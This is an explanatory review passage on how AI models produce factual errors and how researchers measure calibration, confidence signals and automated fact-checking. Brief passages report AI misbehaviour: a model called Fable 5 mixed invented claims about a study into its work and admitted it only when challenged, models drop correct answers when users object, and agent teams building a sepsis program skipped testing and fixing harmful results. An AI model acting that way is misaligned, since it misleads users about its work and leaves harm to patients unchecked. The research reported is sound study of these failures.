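Most people use language models through finished products, which have their own search tools and instructions. The news is one subject on which researchers have tested these products at scale. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

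Of the assistants' answers about the news, 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind. This figure was widely repeated, for instance by the blog Mr Branding (2025), as the rate at which assistants misrepresent the news. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and were serious in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, which is the more relevant figure for factual error. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, mostly because of its sourcing.

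Human experts graded the answers, which is a strength of the study. But the broadcasters chose the questions and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which few users do. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies treat their work. The answers date from the spring of 2025, and the products now use much better models. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, used 100 questions and found significant problems in 51% of answers.

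In April 2026, *The New York Times* published an analysis by Oumi, an AI start-up, of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Oumi entered the SimpleQA questions into Google Search and used its own AI system to check the summaries. It found 85% of them accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the summaries. Among accurate summaries, the share not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. The answers had become more accurate but harder to confirm by following the links. Google objected that the SimpleQA questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for. The first objection is partly justified, since Google's own researchers had to correct the set to make SimpleQA Verified. The errors matter less for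 the comparison over time, because Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

### From test scores to everyday questions

AA-Omniscience differs from everyday use in two ways that affect the error rate in opposite directions. Its designers selected questions that leading models find hard, which raises the rate. A model is much less likely to be wrong about the capital of France than about an obscure legal provision. But the instructions also warn the model not to guess, which should lower the rate, and ordinary users rarely include a warning like that. Nobody can correct for both differences without knowing what people ask and how each model behaves without the warning.

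The grader is another source of uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues used a Gemini model because its marks agreed with human marks better than those of the other models they tried. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for several of its tests in August, scores rose slightly, though no tested model had changed. A grader is unlikely to misjudge an answer as short as "24.8". It is much more likely to make a mistake when deciding whether a web page supports a paragraph, so small differences on HalluHard or in Oumi's analysis are less reliable than small differences on AA-Omniscience.

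OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that is closer to ordinary use than these are. OpenAI gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let them search the web, and had another model check the responses for factual errors. The checking model found at least one major error in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning and in 22% of those from the earlier model o3. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because only OpenAI has the conversations, and other developers have not adopted a common method that would make their figures comparable.

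Even if researchers used the same method, they would have to agree on what to count. Suppose 2% of a model's factual claims are false and the errors are independent. An answer with 20 claims then has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. For answers of that length, researchers would report an error rate of 2% if they counted false claims, or 33% if they counted answers containing any false claim.

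## Whether models can tell when they are wrong

A model that gets 12% of questions wrong would do much less harm if it marked the wrong answers as doubtful. To do this, it needs a confidence score that is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Researchers can obtain such a score in several ways, and they test it by checking how often answers at each confidence level are right.

### Measuring calibration

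Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and two are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers:

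$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right| = \frac{5}{10}\,|0.8-0.9|+\frac{5}{10}\,|0.4-0.6| = 0.15$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. The Brier score, which Damani and colleagues built into a training reward, needs no bins. It averages the squared gaps between confidence $q_i$ and outcome $c_i$ (1 or 0):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(q_i-c_i)^2 = \frac{4(0.1)^2+1(0.9)^2+2(0.4)^2+3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225$$

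Lower is better for both. The table compares this model, A, with two others:

| Model | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five, 60% on five | 4 and 2 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| B | 30% on all ten | 3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 50% on all ten | 9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated but wrong 70% of the time, while Model C is right 90% of the time and has the worst calibration of the three. B also gives all ten answers the same confidence, so a reader can't use it to tell which three are right. The last column shows AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation.

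Each measure has a weakness. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and that a model can bring ECE close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy, as B does. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. AUROC doesn't measure the size of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 usable conjectures, it forecast an average 62% chance of success but settled nine, or 10%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

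The AUROC, however, was 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician who relied on the forecasts would have expected far too many proofs but had a fair idea of where to start. There were only nine successes, and some shared a method of proof, so the ranking might not hold up in a larger test. Predicting success on a problem also differs from judging a finished answer.

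### The probability of the answer's tokens

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model already gave to each token of its answer. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for six Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answering short trivia questions. If a model writes "April" with probability 0.9 and then "1" with probability 0.4, the average is −0.51, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.6 per token. The AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance, so the signal was useful even in the smallest model.

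Anyone who runs a model can read the probabilities it assigns to its answers with almost no extra work, but many commercial services do not show them to customers. The probabilities also mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. A model might divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each would have a low probability even if the model never named another city.

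Confident errors are a worse problem. If every page in the training text repeated the misprint that Mia Holdner was born on April 7, a well-fitted model would give that date a probability close to 1. Asaria and colleagues broke down the remaining errors and found that the model answered 36% of all questions wrongly with a probability too high for the signal to flag.

### Confidence stated in words

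Anyone can ask a chatbot to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. This takes only a few extra tokens and no access to the model's internals. However, the rating is also generated text. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The best large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions about details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence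 every time. Its lower score means that it was, on average, more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model released at about the same time as the leaders, scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one volunteer is too few for a human benchmark. Multiple choice makes the task easier, because one of the four options is always right.

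*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested flagship models from six companies on 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, running each question three times. When the model received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. When Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it was close to calibrated, with an average stated confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. It was right on only 65% of the 20 answers where it stated a confidence between 80% and 89%.

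These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence, because Sánchez's grading program marked some right answers wrong when they used an unexpected date format or abbreviation. When given a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents, the six models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of the answers marked wrong. After Sánchez provisionally corrected the marking, the share fell but was still about 50%.

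Newer models also seem to be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether a text was faithful to its source, their judgements matched their stated confidence better than their predecessors' did. However, a model's judgement and its stated confidence can agree and both be wrong.

A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models how likely an answer was to be right, presenting the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. A deployer can therefore reduce overconfidence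 without retraining by pasting the answer into the user's message before asking about it.

This does not help with the misprinted birthday. If April 7 is the only date in the training data, nothing there would lead the model to give it low confidence, regardless of who seems to have written it.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Sampling several answers to the same question can therefore provide a measure of confidence. Suppose a model answers the question about Mia Holdner ten times, giving "April 1", "1 April" or "the first of April" six times, July 14 three times and May 2 once. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their shares as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The largest share, 0.6, can serve as the model's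 confidence in April 1.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses all the shares:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different dates would give 2.30. Grouping by meaning counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, but it takes a lot of computation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and, for most of the non-mathematical tests, used another language model to extract and group the answers.

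Sampling detects an error only if the model's answers vary. If the model says April 7 all ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for a fact it gets right every time. Unanswerable questions can cause a similar failure. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of separating answerable from unanswerable questions on ten open models. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that a model can decline every time or accept a false premise every time, and the entropy is low in both cases.

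Asking several models may catch an error that only one of them makes, but they often fail on the same questions. In Sánchez's test with mixed documents, at least four of the six models failed on 47% of the questions that any of them got wrong. This fell to 14% under the corrected marking, so the size of the overlap is uncertain, but the errors were correlated under both markings.

### Probes that read activations

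As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and returns a probability, for example that the model's answer is right. To build one, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations and trains the probe to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Running the finished probe takes very little computation, but building it requires access to the model's internals and a supply of checked answers.

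In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, a detector of this kind called HaMI had an average AUROC of about 0.84, far above semantic entropy's. HaMI's training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, which may explain part of its lead.

A probe can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it could answer a question. They went further than an ordinary probe by fine-tuning the whole model along with an added output. The training target was the model's success rate over 30 attempts at each trivia question. The AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a story-completion task, where it rose to 0.85 only after they added that kind of task to the training.

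Probes have one advantage over the other signals because their labels bring in some information from outside the model. But the labels cover only the questions used to train the probe. If the model learned a false birthday from many consistent pages, its activations may look just like those for a true one, in which case the probe couldn't tell them apart.

### Calibration before and after post-training

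Base models tend to be calibrated because a miscalibrated one could easily lower its training loss. Nakkiran and colleagues extended this argument from tokens to meanings. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a base model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making that answer slightly less likely on all such questions, however it words the answer. To do this, before it produces the first word, it needs an internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed.

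That estimate is easy to learn for a question about the capital of France and hard for a problem that takes many steps. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a model answers directly, but does not predict it when the model writes out its reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When they reasoned first on grade-school mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

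Researchers agree that post-training often damages calibration, but they have disagreed about which stage causes the damage. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 showed good calibration before reinforcement learning and much worse calibration after. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B one stage at a time and found that supervised fine-tuning (instruction tuning) caused most of the harm and reinforcement learning added little. Fine-tuning did more harm with synthetic, repetitive examples than with varied ones written by volunteers, and the harm generally grew with each pass through the data.

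Kadavath and colleagues had found that they could largely reverse the damage by adjusting the temperature, a setting that divides the model's raw token scores before the software converts them into probabilities. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three different tests. At that setting, a split of 98% to 2% between two options becomes about 83% to 17%. Changing the temperature doesn't affect which options rank higher, so reinforcement learning had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without scrambling their order. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change cannot repair.

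Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm the loss of calibration in newer open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. After tuning, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19, while accuracy improved by almost four percentage points. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's, raised the ECE to 0.22. The increase varied widely between models, from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma.

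These comparisons treat post-training as a single step. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages for one family of models based on Mistral-7B. The version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model, was significantly miscalibrated. Their explanation is that training on example answers uses the same loss as pretraining, which penalises misplaced confidence, while preference training has no such penalty.

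This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, but differences between the two experiments could explain the discrepancy. Zhu and colleagues made three passes through a small dataset, enough to overfit the model, and they measured token probabilities instead of agreement among sampled answers. Both stages can probably do harm, depending on the data and the length of training. Both experiments used models much smaller than current flagships.

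Post-training can also make measurements of a model's confidence less stable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version, so confidence measured on one wording may not apply to another.

### When signals of doubt do not change the answer

A model can produce a useful signal of doubt and still state a falsehood. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash". They made the terms and names by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They either asked models whether the thing existed or asked a question that assumed it did, such as what it meant or where it happened.

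When asked whether an invented thing existed, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters said it did in 16.2% of cases. When asked what it meant, they gave a meaning in 33.4%. For example, Gemma 3 12B placed an invented Delta Air train crash in North Tarrytown, New York. If the models were asked both questions about the same terms, then in at least 17% of cases they explained something that they did not say existed when asked.

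The gap does not prove that the models had the knowledge and failed to use it. A question such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" suggests that it may not, and a model can respond to that wording without having any information about the term. Some of the models that did best on invented terms were also more likely to decline questions about common real terms. Still, how a question is phrased clearly affects whether the user gets a warning.

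Larger models show the gap too. Jung and Gonen ran four Gemini models on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly affirmed that the term existed in 6% of cases and supplied a meaning in 42%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 7% and 40%. When asked directly, these models identified invented terms more reliably than most of the small ones, but they still supplied definitions. None of the four is Google's current flagship, and the test did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's commercial models.

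Nguyen and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They compared the model's scores for two possible first tokens, the highest-scoring one that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The commit-abstain margin, as they call it, is the first score minus the second. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the abstaining one.

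Across ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Scaling parts of each model up or down showed that a small set, typically about 5% of the components examined, had most of the influence on the margin. The components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

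Strengthening the abstaining parts is not enough to fix this. At moderate strength, it reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from about 30% to 20%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to about 42%. A small classifier that read each part's contribution separately was 12 percentage points more accurate than the models' own decisions and reduced wrongful abstentions to 13%. The models therefore had information about answerability that they lost when they added the contributions together.

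Nguyen and colleagues repeated the method on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters and again improved on the models' own decisions. The main limit on their result is that they studied questions that nobody could answer from the information available, and did not study wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, such as when Mia Holdner's birthday is.

Asaria and colleagues trained models to say "I'm not sure" when their token probabilities were low. They replaced the answers to which a model had given the lowest probabilities with "I'm not sure", left its other answers unchanged and fine-tuned the model on the result, without having to check whether any answer was right. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was wrong on 44.5% of questions. Afterward it answered 38% of them, and 16.4% of those answers were wrong. A version trained with checked answers did about equally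 well, with 14.9% wrong.

If the original model attempted every question, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to about 6% of all questions, but right answers fell too, from about 56% to 32%. The method also trains the model to repeat its most confident mistakes, because it keeps every high-probability answer as a training example.

Asking a model to reconsider is not a reliable way to find its errors. While preparing the paper, Sánchez used Fable 5 as an assistant and noticed that it had combined accurate tables with invented claims about how the study worked. Fable 5 admitted this only after Sánchez had checked the source documents and challenged it. Such an admission is weak evidence that a model can detect its errors, since Yao and colleagues found that models also change correct answers when a user objects.

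Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often decline to explain invented terms, probably because the search finds no matching pages, which is evidence from outside the model. The researchers expect search to help less with rare terms that do exist, because a few matching pages may prompt an answer without containing enough information to support it.

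## Checking outputs by machine

A program can check a model's answer against outside sources. It splits the answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each, checks whether the evidence supports the claim, and corrects or flags any unsupported claims. Measures of the model's own confidence take less computation, but they miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

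Suppose a chatbot writes, "Mia Holdner was born on July 14. She taught chemistry in Leeds." A checking program has a language model split this into three claims, about her birthday, her subject and her city, and replace "She" with "Mia Holdner" so that each claim makes sense on its own. The program turns each claim into a search query. It finds an obituary that gives her birthday as April 1, and a staff list that names her as a chemistry teacher but doesn't mention a city. A language model then compares each claim with these pages. It rejects the birthday, accepts the subject and finds no support for the city, which may still be true. The program can correct the date and mark Leeds for a person to look up.

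Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for these programs. They checked single claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score of an answer $y$, given a trusted source $C$, is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

The answer about Mia Holdner would score 1/3. Min and colleagues had models write biographies and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to compare them with Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which used web search, 71.5%. The researchers then automated the process, and the automated scores were within two percentage points of the human ones. Single verdicts can be less reliable than the average, because opposite errors cancel out. If a checker passes ten false claims and flags ten true ones, it makes twenty mistakes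 but the average is still exactly right.

The formula also favours answers that contain few claims. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for revising answers after a check, uses a measure that also counts how many supported claims an answer contains, up to a target number. With a target of 20, an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 18%, while an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 90%.

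SAFE, a checker from 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a language model writes up to five queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then gives a verdict. Fan and colleagues point out that the search service returns only short snippets of each page. SAFE may therefore reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

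The checker that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard opens the full page or PDF. They compared it with two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on some 120 claims about research papers. When judging whether a source supported a claim, the checker agreed with the students' joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement comes from claims that are hard for anyone to judge.

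### How many false claims get through

Agreement rates can make a checker look better than it is. If 95% of claims are true, a program that passes everything is right 95% of the time. The share of unsupported claims that a checker passes is more informative. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this share for five earlier checkers and their own.

The newer checkers keep the basic design, as *ElementCheck* (2026) notes in its comparison. VeriScore leaves out opinions and other statements that nobody can check. FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then extracts and judges the claims together. People labelled the claims in the table's first test, and the second test comes from VeriFastScore's own data.

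| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed, human-labelled test | Unsupported claims passed, VeriFastScore test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 36 | 47% | 57% |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% | 64% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50% | 55% |
| FIRE | 38 | 48% | 64% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36% | 38% |
| EAVer | 3 | 36% | 42% |

Even the best of these passed more than a third of the claims it should have rejected. The older pipelines ran on GPT-4.1, and a stronger model might do better, though Claude Opus 4.8, working without search, still passed 42% of unsupported claims on the human-labelled test and 69% on the other test. The figures also exclude any claims that the program failed to extract and so never checked.

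EAVer is a model with 8 billion parameters that Zheng and colleagues trained on 1,447 worked examples. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the steps in those examples. EAVer needs few searches because it groups claims about the same person or event, searches only if it has less than high confidence in at least one of them, and then writes a short note on what it found, which it uses for the whole group.

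Its confidence does not reliably indicate its accuracy. It was right on 85% of the claims where its confidence was high, 67% where it was medium and 80% where it was low. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims with unusual names lead to precise searches, while familiar ones lead to broad searches and pages that are easy to misread. For example, a search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

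Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false. This is close to the rate OpenAI measured in 2025, when 4.5% of the claims GPT-5 made with reasoning and search were incorrect on prompts from ChatGPT. If the checker catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it catches 45 of the 50 false claims. It also flags about 48 of the 950 true claims, so slightly more than half of its flags are mistaken.

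In general, if $f$ is the share of claims that are false, $c$ the share of false claims the checker catches and $w$ the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of passing claims that are false} = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-w)}$$

The table keeps $f$ and $w$ at 5% and varies $c$. The middle row uses EAVer's catch rate on the human-labelled test, assuming EAVer would catch false claims as often as unsupported ones.

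| False claims caught | False claims that pass | Share of passing claims that are false | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 64% | 18 | 2.0% | 60% |
| 40% | 30 | 3.2% | 70% |

Judging by the evidence from Zheng and colleagues, the lower rows are more realistic than the first. Even a check that catches only 40% of false claims reduces their share from 5% to about 3%, which may be worthwhile if it takes few resources to run.

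The mistaken flags are a reason not to delete flagged claims automatically. With a 90% catch rate, deletion would remove 45 false statements and 48 true ones. The share of mistaken flags rises as models become more accurate. If only 1% of the claims were false, 85% of the same checker's flags would be mistaken, because there would be fewer false claims to catch but about as many true ones to flag by mistake.

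### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A checker's catch rate depends on which model wrote the answer. If the checker and the model that wrote the answer both learned Mia Holdner's birthday from the same misprinted pages, a checker that relies on memory will pass the wrong date, April 7. Adding a second checker may not help. Two checkers that each catch 90% of false claims would together let through about one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten, the same as a single checker, if they always missed the same claims.

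Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

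Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more of the same mistakes, so it makes sense to use a checker from another company. However, pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, weaker models got marks that were too high, because wrong answers that matched the key were counted as correct.

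Those models are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared language models with another kind of automated judge, sold specifically for making decisions. The two kinds made correlated errors, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's more powerful version. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct labels.

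A checker that reads evidence depends less on what it has memorised, but it can still misread that evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested this by giving every checker the same passages for each of 300 real-world claims. The passages included the evidence that human fact-checkers had collected, along with irrelevant text. The checker had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. A model with 9 billion parameters got 186 claims right, while a model from the same family with 27 billion got 156, mainly because it declined to decide more often.

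They also tried dividing the work between models and ordinary code. Two models proposed quotations for and against the claim, and code checked that the quotations were in the passages. Another model, the auditor, judged what each quotation showed without knowing which side had proposed it. Code then worked out the verdict from the remaining quotations. This procedure gave no verdict on almost half of the claims, and the verdicts it did give were right 77–81% of the time. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the procedure more reliable or its errors more independent.

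The procedure still helped when combined with a single model. Using its verdicts where it gave them, and the 9-billion-parameter model's where it abstained, raised the number of correct verdicts from the model's 186 to 195. Asking the same model five times and taking the majority gave 196, with a similar amount of computation. These were small open models, and the researchers deliberately included many claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence, so current flagship models would probably do better. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that assigning models separate roles makes them independent checkers.

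### Search results and citations

Developers can also reduce errors by having the model search before it writes, so that it can, for example, copy a date of birth from an obituary instead of relying on its weights. The answer can then link to the source so that readers can check it. If the source contains an error, the model will probably repeat it.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that 3.7% of GPT-5's claims on FActScore's biography prompts were wrong when it used reasoning but not search. With search, 1.0% were wrong. For the earlier o3, the error rate was 24.2% without search and 5.7% with it. Wikipedia covers the people in these biographies, so the facts are easy to find.

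Search helps less with specialised questions. On HalluHard, where a claim counts as hallucinated if its citation doesn't support it, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60% to 30%. The rate fell from 84% to 30% on research questions and from 86% to 29% on medical guidelines, but rose from 26% to 29% on coding questions, where the test looks for invented packages and functions. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search halved the rate on coding questions but made results slightly worse on legal cases. Both models are about a year old, but the results show that the benefit of search varies with the subject and the model.

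Search is much better at preventing invented references than at making sure real ones support the text. Fan and colleagues counted the two failures separately on research questions. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or non-existent reference fell from 39% to 7%, while the share whose content the reference did not support fell from 84% to 30%, so most of the remaining failures involved real sources. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not catch this error.

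One cause is that the model may see very little of the page it cites. Many papers are available only as PDFs, which the models in HalluHard could not open directly from search results. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) varied how much of each source a small model received. Increasing the amount from 400 to 1,500 characters raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%. Supplying the right sources did not help when the model saw only 400 characters of each. A developer can therefore improve citations by showing the model more of each source, though this makes the inputs longer.

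The same problem occurs in ordinary conversations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed chat histories donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and reran some of the prompts on newer models. Only 1–2% of citations were invented links, but the citation immediately after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Other claims were supported by another cited page, or by a page that the search found but the answer did not cite. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned, and these were the least accurate.

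A reader who follows the nearest link may fail to confirm a true statement, as with Google's AI Overviews. Software can do some of this checking. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a program that extracts each sentence with its citation, fetches the cited page and compares the two. This is easier than open-ended fact-checking because the citation identifies the page to check, but the comparison cannot establish whether the page itself is right.

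### Teams of agents

Many newer products divide research among several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own tools and instructions. One searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final text. Each time information passes between them, a detail can change or lose its citation.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors through three open-source research systems. They compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received, so that inherited mistakes were not counted against it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 4% of the extracts copied from single pages had errors. When an agent summarised all the results of a search, 62% of its sentences had a factual or citation error, and the rate rose to 71% in the notes based on these summaries. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered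 only 20 research tasks and the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of sentences.

The orchestrator had a lower error rate per sentence, 31%, but it produced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About a third of its errors were statements its input did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues told it not to use uncited information and gave it the original extracts instead of another agent's notes. Together, these changes raised the share of properly supported claims by about five percentage points.

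Dividing the work can also leave nobody checking the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In the team, a manager split the program among eight coders, giving each one part.

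The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to read the agents' transcripts and found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records, notice harmful results, or fix the ones they noticed. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which bystanders were slower to help when others were present.

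Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 when the researchers adjusted for whether anyone in the run had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, although a statistical adjustment cannot prove the cause. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the same behaviours explained less of the gap, and Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the first task, had the smallest.

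Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. On the sepsis task, this brought teams up to the level of single agents.

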